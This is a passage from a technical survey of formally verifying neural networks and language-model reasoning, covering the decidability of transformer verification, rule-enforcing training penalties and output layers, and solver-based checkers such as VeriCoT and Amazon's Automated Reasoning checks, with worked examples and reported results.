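The third layer checks neighbouring tiles. The tile to the right is one position later, and the vertical neighbour of a tile in row r is r + 1 positions later. For example, position 4 is in row 2, so attention goes from there to position 7. A fourth layer collects the results, and the transformer accepts only if every check succeeded. It therefore accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that always answered correctly could decide whether any tiling puzzle is solvable.

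This result holds even if the number of digits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Sälzer and colleagues found two restrictions that do make the question decidable.

If the length of the text is limited, a program can try every text, but the problem is still NP-complete. If the limit is part of the query and written in decimal, the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete, because a short query can then concern a very long text. A limit of a million, for example, takes only seven digits. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs, and its hardest problems have no fast method even if P = NP.

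The other restriction is to store every number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. Such a transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any very long text it accepts contains stretches that can be removed without changing the result. A verifier therefore only has to search texts up to a certain length. That length can be exponential in the size of the model, and Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

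Earlier work left open whether the problem is also undecidable with softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is, even with two attention layers and no position code. These transformers can count symbols and test polynomial conditions on the counts. For example, if a text has three a's and two b's, its counts solve the equation A² − 2B² = 1, because 9 − 8 = 1. No program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, so none can decide, for every such transformer, whether it accepts any text. As in the earlier result, the precision has to grow with the length of the text.

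Language models that write out intermediate steps can do still more. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they can write an unlimited number of such steps. In that idealised setting, it is undecidable even whether the model will ever finish its answer.

### Small transformers that count very far

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simpler kind of transformer. It uses unique hard attention, so each position receives the content of only the one other position with the highest score. Ties are broken by choosing the leftmost or the rightmost position. The transformer has no position code, so its only information about order comes from masking, which limits attention to earlier positions or to later ones.

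These models can still check a counter. In one example, the text consists of blocks, each with a four-digit binary number and a letter: 0000a#0001b#0010c# and so on up to 1111. At each "#", the transformer attends to the previous "#" and checks that the number has increased by one. The shortest text that passes has 16 blocks. With 20 digits instead of four, the transformer is only slightly larger, but the shortest passing text has more than a million blocks.

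Bergsträßer and colleagues then use the blocks as numbered cells and arrange them in many consecutive rows. To compare a cell with the same cell in the previous row, the transformer attends to the most recent block with the same number. The rows can then record the steps of a simple machine, as in the tiling proof. With ten-digit binary numbers, a row has 1,024 cells, enough for a machine that counts through all 1,024-digit binary numbers. That takes at least 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 2 × 10³⁰⁸. So the shortest text that a small transformer accepts can be far too long for anyone to write down.

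They conclude that the question is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case a verifier needs an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. They show that this much memory is enough by translating the transformer into a temporal logic formula, at most exponentially longer, that existing methods can check. It is equally hard to decide whether two transformers accept the same texts, which anyone replacing a model with a compressed copy would want to know.

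### Why the results do not conflict

The two lines of work reach different answers because they make different assumptions about the model:

| Attention | Information about order | Numbers | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | Position code without limit | Exact, or precision grows with the text | Undecidable |
| Hardmax, limited text length | Position code without limit | Exact | NP- or NEXPTIME-complete |
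| Softmax | None | Precision grows with the text | Undecidable |
| Softmax or hardmax | Any position code | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention | Masking | Exact or fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |

Unique hard attention copies the content of one position instead of averaging over several. Without a positional encoding, every input also starts from the same finite set of values, one per symbol. The model can therefore produce only finitely many values, however long the input is, so verification is decidable even with exact arithmetic. Models in the undecidable classes can produce infinitely many values.

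The results for fixed precision come closer to contradicting each other. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that the question is in NEXPTIME for transformers without masking if the position code eventually repeats, whereas EXPSPACE-complete problems are probably harder. But the EXPSPACE-hardness proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues needs masking, and ties that go to the rightmost position, to find the most recent block with a given number. If attention goes to earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost, their problem is in NEXPTIME too.

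### What a verifier can still do

No automatic method can be sound, complete and fast for all the models in any of these transformer classes. For the undecidable classes, no method can be both sound and complete, even with unlimited time. ReLU networks differ because a fast, sound and complete method for them would exist if P equalled NP.

These statements are about whole classes of models, and a particular model may be easy to verify, as the ACAS Xu results show. A deployed language model has fixed precision and a limited input length, so every question about a single response is decidable in principle. Checking every possible input is impractical, however, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 words.

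Incomplete verifiers avoid these limits, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out that all existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete. Researchers construct the hard cases by hand, and it is unclear how often trained models resemble them. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact counters, and suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot contain them.

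### The refuted hypothesis

NP-completeness does not show how slow the worst case has to be. For that, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis put the worst-case time for satisfiability problems at exponential. More precisely, it held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Bollig's translation uses one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the hypothesis implied that exact verification takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs.

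In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and which also counts the solutions. NP-hardness therefore no longer supports exponential lower bounds. For example, Froese and colleagues had used the hypothesis to argue that going through a network's linear pieces one by one is essentially optimal. That conclusion is now unsupported, but their link to the clique problem still holds, as does NP-completeness.

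The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer can store an input that large. The results on undecidability, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE still hold because they never depended on ETH.

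### A proof about the world needs a model of the world

A verifier can prove things only about mathematical objects, even with unlimited time. To prove that a car stays on the road, someone has to describe the car, the road and the wind mathematically.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building safety cases around such a description. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. They argue that highly autonomous or safety-critical systems need this kind of guarantee and that the main alternatives, including testing, are inadequate.

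The crosswind car is a small example. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on wind and sensor error. Daggitt and colleagues' vancomycin device, whose world model describes a patient's body, shows progress since 2024.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can produce strong guarantees about the physical world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide a complete set of rules for deducing the effects of an AI system's actions, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He adds that the most worrying threats are among the hardest to model.

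Brian Cantwell Smith raised this objection in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), arguing that a proof relates a program to a model and cannot show that the model fits the world. He described how, in 1960, an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if the specification did not account for the moon.

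The crosswind car can fail in the same way. Suppose it has a perfect sensor and the controller c(x, y) = y − 2x. Its next position then equals the latest change in wind speed. If that change is 4, the car ends up 4 units from the centre, which is 1 unit off the road. The safety theorem is still true, because it assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1.

One reply is that a world model only has to allow for everything that really happens, not predict it exactly. A wider limit on the wind, for example, would include stronger gusts. With the original sensor error, the same controller is provably safe for limits up to almost 2.25. Above 3, no controller is safe, because the gust arrives after the controller has acted and can move the car across a range wider than the road. A model that allows for every real gust can therefore make the safety theorem false.

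Engineers can also compare the world model with observations while the system runs, and switch to a simpler backup when the two disagree. This helps if the problem develops slowly, but in the example, a monitor would detect the gust only after the car had left the road.

Dickson's objection is weakest where people designed the environment. A program runs on a processor whose behaviour its manufacturer has specified in detail, so the world model for a claim about software can be nearly complete. The objection is strongest for claims about people and societies, where even a cautious model is hard to write.

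Dickson also doubted that AI would advance formal verification in time to help. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, and both refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis include proofs in Lean. But 3-SAT has an exact definition, unlike a patient or a city. Even for 3-SAT, a person had to check that the Lean statement expressed the intended result. Szeider checked OpenAI's version and found that it does, though with a weaker bound. Checking a world model in the same way requires measurements of the world.

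## Does training on rules, or building them in, make a system obey them?

Verifying a finished network takes a lot of computation, and for some kinds of model no program can do it in every case. Developers can instead add a penalty for broken rules to the training objective, or attach a final layer that lets only permitted outputs through. Of these two methods, only the final layer guarantees that the network's outputs follow the rules.

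### Networks trained on data alone

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) introduced 243 rules for the dashcam videos that Manginas and colleagues later used. The rules cover 41 labels and permit about 5 million of their 2.2 trillion possible combinations. A typical rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six video models, trained on the labels but not the rules, broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Some of these violations may come from leaving out uncertain labels, because a prediction with no labels breaks two rules. But all six models also labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

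The figures are very different on other tasks. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reports violation rates between 10% and 20% on four datasets and at most 0.1% on seven others. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) tested networks that generate artificial data tables. A rule for such a table might require a patient's maximum haemoglobin to be at least the minimum. In 13 of 25 settings, more than half of the generated records broke a rule.

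### Turning a rule into a penalty

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce a number called the loss. To include a rule in the loss, developers need a measure of how badly an output breaks the rule. A differentiable logic translates the rule's logical formula into such a measure, with a slope that training can use to adjust the weights.

Fuzzy logics use truth values between 0 and 1. The network's outputs serve as the truth values of the labels, and a formula for each connective combines them into a truth value for the whole rule. The penalty is 1 minus that value. There are several fuzzy logics, and they can give the same rule different truth values. The table applies three of them to the rule "if the light is red, brake", where a is the truth value of "red light" and b is the truth value of "brake". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) lists the first two formulas.

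| Logic | Truth of the rule | Penalty for a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | Penalty for a = 0.9, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Product | 1 − a + ab | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gödel | max(1 − a, b) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Suppose a label counts as present when its value is above 0.5. The first output then breaks the rule, because it reports a red light and no braking, while the second obeys it. Gödel logic penalises the first output more, product logic penalises both equally, and Łukasiewicz logic penalises the second more, even though it obeys the rule.

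Logic tensor networks, which Belle and colleagues count among the best-known methods of this kind, extend fuzzy penalties to first-order rules. They represent each object as a list of numbers and compute "for every" as a kind of average over the objects in the training data.

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) measures how far a rule is violated with a penalty, which is 0 when the rule holds and has no upper limit. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) sets out the translation, in which a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If the score for "accelerate" must not exceed the score for "brake", and the scores are 2 and 1.5, the penalty is 0.5.

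Semantic loss uses the weighted model counting described earlier to compute p, the probability that the rules hold, and sets the penalty to −log p. In the driving example, p = 0.724, so the penalty is 0.32. Two rules with the same meaning always get the same penalty, which fuzzy logics don't ensure. In product logic, for example, "red and red" has a truth value of only 0.36 when "red" has 0.6. However, the counting can be very slow.

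None of these choices is best for every rule. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) found that fuzzy logics worked better than DL2 for implications, while DL2 was slightly better for a rule about groups of classes. There is also a theoretical obstacle. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no formula for "and" can have all three of these desirable properties: "A and A" equals A, the grouping of terms does not matter, and improving any part of a rule always reduces the penalty. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result.

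### What a low penalty proves

Developers compute the penalty on training examples, so a penalty of zero does not guarantee that the system obeys the rule on other inputs. With Bollig's untidy network, for example, 3,000 random training points would probably miss the small region where the error exceeds 0.8. The penalty would then be exactly zero and would not cause training to change the network.

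A common remedy is to search around each training example for the worst violation and penalise that. Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for handwritten digits this way. The rule was that the correct digit must keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. They then attacked the networks with a similar search, and also ran the verifier Marabou on a random sample of test images, with 30 seconds per query. These are averages over five training runs:

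| Penalty | Accuracy | Withstood the attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The attack found few violations in the networks trained with fuzzy penalties, but Marabou found a counterexample for almost every image. One likely reason is that the attack, like the training, follows the slope of a penalty. Fuzzy penalties can go flat once the rule holds, so the attack has no slope to follow toward nearby violations.

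Quantitative Linear Logic, designed by Flinkow and colleagues, lets the loss fall below zero when the rule holds by a margin, so training can keep widening that margin. The result of training with it had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem linking the size of the loss to whether the rule holds.

Penalties were even less effective at enforcing the driving rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried penalties based on three fuzzy logics on all six video models, and none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

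### Training for a later proof

Certified training replaces the search for bad inputs with bound propagation around each training example. The loss then penalises the worst value that the bounds allow. Sound bounds cover every input in the region around the example, including any that a search might miss.

If the rule covers one fixed region, as in the crosswind car example, and the final bound over that region satisfies the rule, the bound already proves that the system obeys it. For rules about small changes to an image, each new image still needs its own calculation after certified training, though the training makes that calculation more likely to succeed.

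It also tends to reduce accuracy, because it penalises loose bounds as well as real violations. Bollig's exact maximum network satisfies the earlier rule that its output must stay below 1.2, but its interval upper bound was 2, so the loss penalises an excess of 0.8. A network that computes the average of the same two inputs has an upper bound of 1 and incurs no penalty. Training therefore pushes the network away from the right function towards one that is easier to bound.

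In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled nearly all its runs on the networks trained for easier verification. But the two CIFAR-10 networks among them were only about 85% accurate, while larger networks with ordinary training exceed 95%.

### A layer that corrects the output

Other developers leave the network unchanged and correct its answers. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides a software package for this. The user writes the rules in a text file, with lines such as "not traffic light, or red, or yellow, or green", and the package builds a layer that enforces them. One method used in such layers, CCN+ (Coherent-by-Construction Network+), corrects yes-or-no outputs one at a time in a fixed order. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) extends the idea to choices among several values.

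A small example shows how CASPER works. Suppose a car has two rules:

- If the light is red, brake.
- If an ambulance is behind, accelerate.

The network gives "red light" a probability of 0.7, "ambulance" 0.6 and "accelerate" 0.8. The most likely values are therefore a red light, an ambulance and acceleration, which break the first rule.

The developers prepare the layer once, before it processes any input:

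1. They choose an order, here light, ambulance, action.
2. The compiler starts with the last item. If the light is red and an ambulance is behind, no action obeys both rules. The compiler therefore adds a third rule: there cannot be both a red light and an ambulance.
3. It then checks the ambulance and the light in the same way and finds no further conflicts.

The layer then processes the network's output in the chosen order:

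1. No rule restricts the light on its own, so "red" stays.
2. With a red light, the added rule permits only "no ambulance". The layer moves the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to almost exactly 0.5 each, with "no ambulance" slightly ahead.
3. With a red light, the car must brake. The layer evens out 0.8 and 0.2 in the same way, with "brake" slightly ahead.

The final output is a red light, no ambulance, and braking, which obeys both rules. Without the added rule, the layer would have kept the ambulance in step 2 and had no permitted action left in step 3.

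Konathala and colleagues prove that, with this layer, the highest-scoring values satisfy all the rules for any network, input and order, provided the rules don't contradict each other outright. The guarantee comes entirely from the layer, so nobody has to analyse the network. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a correct implementation, so the earlier warnings about deployed code still apply.

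### What the guarantee costs

Preparing the layer takes the most computation, and the amount grows exponentially with the conflict width. This width is the largest number of earlier items that the rules, including the added ones, tie to a single later item. With ten possible values per item and a conflict width of 20, the limit that Konathala and colleagues prove is above 10²¹ steps. Many practical rules involve only a few items at a time and stay far below this.

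Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on maps from the video game Warcraft II. Given a map, a network must output the minimum-weight path from one corner to the opposite corner. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal. The team removed loops from the paths before scoring them and stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example.

| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 | Cheapest, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Cheapest, 30 × 30 |
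|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Trained with CASPER, layer then removed | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER throughout | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |

The second row suggests that the network learned little about the rules from training with the layer. Without the layer, the trained network was about as likely to produce an invalid path as one that had never had it. Almost all the benefit came from the layer correcting the output.

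The correction also made the answers more accurate here, but it doesn't always. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks with 15 yes-or-no outputs and rules of varying tightness. In the three tighter settings, an ordinary network broke the rules in 4% to 10% of cases. CCN+ removed every violation, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.0 percentage point to a loss of 1.6, with the loss under the tightest rules. A solver that finds the nearest permitted output also removed every violation and raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.9 points.

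The ambulance example suggests that the solver does better because a layer that works in a fixed order never changes a value it has already set. CASPER changed two of the three values, but changing only the light would have been enough, since "no red light, ambulance, accelerate" obeys both rules.

The nearest permitted output isn't always the best correction either. On the driving videos, changing as few labels as possible slightly lowered the precision of all six models. Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided this loss by giving a smaller penalty to changes in labels that the model usually gets wrong. Finding the smallest correction is NP-complete, but their solver took about a millisecond per prediction.

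Buleshnyi and colleagues got the largest gains from a network that predicts the outputs in sequence, taking earlier ones into account. Although the network was never given the rules, it raised accuracy by 3.1 to 7.5 points and broke the rules in at most 1.1% of cases. It produced no violations when tested in the tightest setting, but this doesn't guarantee that it never will.

### Whole answers and grammars

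A semantic probabilistic layer assigns probabilities to whole combinations of outputs. It gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the ambulance example, four of the eight combinations obey both rules. If the three outputs are independent, these four have a total probability of 0.32. Rescaling raises the probability of "No red light, ambulance, accelerate" from 0.144 to 0.45, and that of CASPER's answer from 0.056 to 0.175. The layer needs a compiled circuit to do this for larger problems, and in the Warcraft test it timed out even on the small maps.

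Language models can use a similar method to produce text in a fixed format, such as valid program code. A grammar defines which texts are allowed. Before the model picks each word or symbol, a program works out which choices could still lead to an allowed text and sets the probability of all others to zero. Any text the model finishes therefore fits the grammar, but a length limit can stop the model before it finishes. Chiatti and colleagues class such methods with shield layers.

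Checking one word at a time can distort the model's probabilities. Suppose a grammar allows only "go slowly" and "stop now". The model starts with "go" 90% of the time, but then continues with "slowly" only 1% of the time, because it nearly always continues with "fast". It starts with "stop" 10% of the time, and then continues with "now" 90% of the time. Without the restriction, "stop now" is therefore ten times as common as "go slowly". With the restriction, the model still starts with "go" 90% of the time but then has to continue with "slowly", so "go slowly" becomes nine times as common as "stop now".

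### Consistent outputs can be false

Suppose the light is red and an ambulance is behind the car. No action obeys both rules, so the layer can satisfy them only by outputting a false description of the scene, and the theorem still holds when it does. In the order used above, the layer marks the ambulance as absent. If the developers put the ambulance first, it marks the light as not red, and the car accelerates.

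The same thing can happen with the red-light rule alone, which the car could easily obey. If the action comes first in the order, the layer keeps "accelerate" and changes "red" to "not red". The car then drives through a red light while its outputs satisfy the rule. Developers can prevent this by putting the light before the action, or by not letting the layer change what the network detects.

Neither training on the rule nor building it in helps if the network misses the light, because the rule relates one output to another and doesn't refer to the image.

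## Can a language model's reasoning be checked against a logic?

A language model's argument can be invalid even when a grammar keeps its text in the right format. To check the argument, researchers translate its written steps into logic and use a solver to test whether each one follows. A successful check supports a claim about that answer only.

Verifying the model would mean proving that it never writes an invalid argument, whatever the prompt. Exact verification is already difficult for transformers with two or three layers, and nobody can test every possible prompt, so such a proof is infeasible for deployed language models.

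### Checking an argument step by step

Language models often reason better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a text known as a chain of thought. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, present a method for checking these chains and illustrate it with a question about benefits. Under the rules, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Does he qualify in 2023? A model answers in four steps:

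1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies.

VeriCoT uses a language model to translate each reasoning step into a formula, which the solver Z3 compares with everything established so far. The formula may follow from that, contradict it, or do neither. In the last case, a language model suggests missing premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these too, drops any that contradict what it has established, and uses Z3 to check whether the step now follows.

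Step 2 becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. At this point VeriCoT has only Charlie's birth year and living arrangements, so the language model suggests that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year:

∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

The step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 follows from the benefit rule, since everyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21. Step 4 then needs no new premise.

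VeriCoT passes a chain of reasoning if every step follows. Otherwise it reports which step failed and whether that step was contradictory, unsupported or untranslatable. The first two are easy to confuse. In one example, a premise sets only an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age. The step "Charlie is at most 15" is consistent with that premise, since a ten-year-old Charlie would satisfy both statements. Feng and colleagues write that the step would contradict the premise, but by their own definitions it is unsupported.

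### The risk in supplying premises

People leave most of their assumptions unstated, so a checker that cannot add premises rejects nearly every chain of reasoning. When Feng and colleagues stopped their checker from adding premises, at most 3.3% of chains passed on any of their three datasets.

But a false step can pass if the language model supplies a false premise to support it. "Anyone who lives with a parent is at most 15" contradicts nothing in the example, and a solver could use it to prove that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues therefore ask a language model to judge the premises. Depending on the dataset, it accepted 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from the source text and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. The judge can also be wrong, so a proof may still rest on a false premise that no solver has checked.

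### How often a validated chain has the right answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. ProofWriter contains small artificial sets of facts and rules, LegalBench-SARA contains tax-law questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts. The fourth column is calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers among the rest | Right answers overall |
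|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |

On ProofWriter, a reasoning chain that passes the check is much more likely to have the right answer than one that fails. The difference is only 8 percentage points for tax law and 4 for biomedicine. In both fields, a failed check is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On tax law, about five in six of the right answers came from chains that failed.

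Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translated chain follows from the translated premises. Even with a perfect record, the method would not be a proof about the original text.

### Claims that resist translation

Some claims, such as "this is a fairly safe investment", can't be sensibly written as a formula. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and sorts them by type. It sends mathematical, logical and temporal claims to a solver, and has a panel of language models vote on vague, probabilistic and common-sense ones.

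Suppose the context states that all cats are mammals and that Felix is a cat. VERGE gives "Felix is a mammal" a score of 1 because it follows from the context, and "Felix barks" a score of 0.7 because it is possible but doesn't follow. A claim that the panel supports scores 0.9. VERGE averages the scores, lowers the result if they vary, and accepts an answer that reaches 0.75 and doesn't contradict itself. Otherwise, the model revises the answer using the solver's feedback, which identifies a small set of claims to change.

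This scoring can favour opinion over proof. An answer with two claims that the panel supports gets 0.9 and passes. An answer with one proved claim and one merely possible claim gets about 0.70 and fails.

Both routes contributed to accuracy in tests with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 70.2% when Singh and colleagues removed the solver. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it fell from 30.5% to 15.2% when they required every claim to be translated into logic. They also warn of "verified hallucinations", in which a language model mistranslates a claim and the solver then proves the wrong statement.

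### Amazon's error rates

Amazon sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks. A company supplies a policy, such as an airline's refund rules, and language models translate it into logic once. People who know the subject can correct the translation. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, several language models translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver then tests whether the conclusion follows.

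An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the system with a park's admission policy:

- Admission costs $50, reduced to 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in fives, and using them caps the discount at 25%.
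- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Without credits, the visit costs (50 × 0.75 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is more than the senior has. With credits, the price before tax is 50 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The senior buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, and tax brings the total to $35.34. The senior has enough for this, so the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both classified the chatbot's answer as valid.

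To measure error rates, An and colleagues ran each of 563 question-and-answer pairs through the system three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. They made most of the wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by removing a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approvals | Right answers approved |
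|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| No repeated translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language models as judges, no solver, all must agree | 396 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |

An and colleagues describe the first row as 99.4% soundness. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that never approves anything would score 100%. They point out this weakness and also report the share of right answers that the checker approves. By contrast, a network verifier is sound only if it never approves a false property.

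They chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone who has just read an approved answer would care more about the share of approvals that are wrong, which is one in 18. By that measure, the three judges without a solver do only slightly worse, and they approve more than twice as many right answers.

The solver has a clearer advantage when a model keeps revising an answer until the checker approves it. The source text contained no answer to 14 of the questions. After up to ten revisions, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one of these questions, the three judges approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14.

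Nobody had corrected the translated policies in these tests. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of correction reduced wrong approvals from two to none in 62 decisions and raised the share of correct answers that were approved from 25% to 45.5%. By the rule of three, zero errors in 62 decisions is compatible with a true error rate of almost 5%. The people making the corrections had also used some of the tests while they worked, and only about a third were held out.

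### A solver checks the formula, not the sentence

The answer in the park example depends on what "final expense" means. The total of $35.34 assumes it means the money the senior actually spends. If the tax applies to the full price of $38.125 instead, the visit costs $35.94 with credits and $35.75 without, so the chatbot's answer of "no" was correct. The solver's arithmetic is correct under both readings, but the solver cannot determine which one is intended.

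Autoformalization is machine translation into a formal logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) measures how often it preserves meaning when engineering requirements are translated into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A language model first rewrites each requirement in a restricted form of English, and a parser converts that into a formula without changing its meaning. A program called Spot then tests whether the formula is contradictory, so that it can never be true, or always true, so that it places no constraint on the system.

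On held-out requirements, 86.2% of the outputs were well formed and passed both tests, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula. So about two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong by that standard.

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of these undetected errors and found that 41% had the wrong grouping. For example, the translator wrote (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r), where U means "until". Let p be "the warning light is on", q "the doors are closed" and r "the motor is off". Suppose the light is on, the doors are open and the motor is running, and the doors close a moment later. The first formula is false, because the light stays on until the doors close but the motor is running at the start. The second is true, because "if the doors are closed, the motor is off" already holds at the start, when the doors are open. Each formula is true in some situations and false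 in others, so Spot's tests don't reveal the mistake.

The 27.8% doesn't measure today's best models, because the translator has only 3 billion parameters and the general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2024. The best of those general-purpose models reached 15.4%. Comparing each output with a single reference can also be too strict. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate translation.

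Spot's tests were more useful during training. Quansah and Bonnah rewarded the translator when its formulas parsed and passed the tests, and penalised it when the formulas needed repair. These rewards and penalties did not depend on the reference meaning, yet the share of correct translations fell to 18.2% without this training.

### Translating back, and translating again

Without a reference formula, researchers can translate a generated formula back into English and compare the result with the original text. In *VeriTrans*, Liu and Srivastva (2026) score the word overlap between the two and keep translations that score at least 75%. They kept 68% of 2,100 specifications, and a solver gave the expected verdict on about 94% of those. The figure for all 2,100 was also 94%, so the filter did not make the remaining translations more reliable. Word overlap is a weak test of meaning because losing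 a "not" changes only one word. Liu and Srivastva say that their test doesn't establish equivalence of meaning.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a stricter version that translates the new English text into logic again, so that a solver can compare the two formulas. They tested it on Texas traffic and wildlife law and used a separate language model to look for changes in meaning. That model flagged about 16% of the rules whose two formulas agreed and 28% of those whose formulas did not. Agreement is therefore some evidence of a faithful translation, although the separate model also makes mistakes.

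A round trip misses an error that both formulas share. For example, if the first translation of the rule "stop at a red light unless an officer waves you through" drops the exception, the new English text is "stop at a red light", and the second formula matches the first exactly.

Using several models reduces the random errors each one makes. In Amazon's test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also lost nearly half of the correct approvals. Using several models does not help when they all mistranslate a sentence in the same way.

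A majority of models can also agree on a formula that is too weak to enforce the requirement. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, give the example "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One translation accepts any valid credential. A stricter one requires both sides to present certificates, and a still stricter one also requires a signed token that authorises payments. If the service must follow card-industry rules that require proof of payment authorisation, the first translation would let violations through, however many models proposed it.

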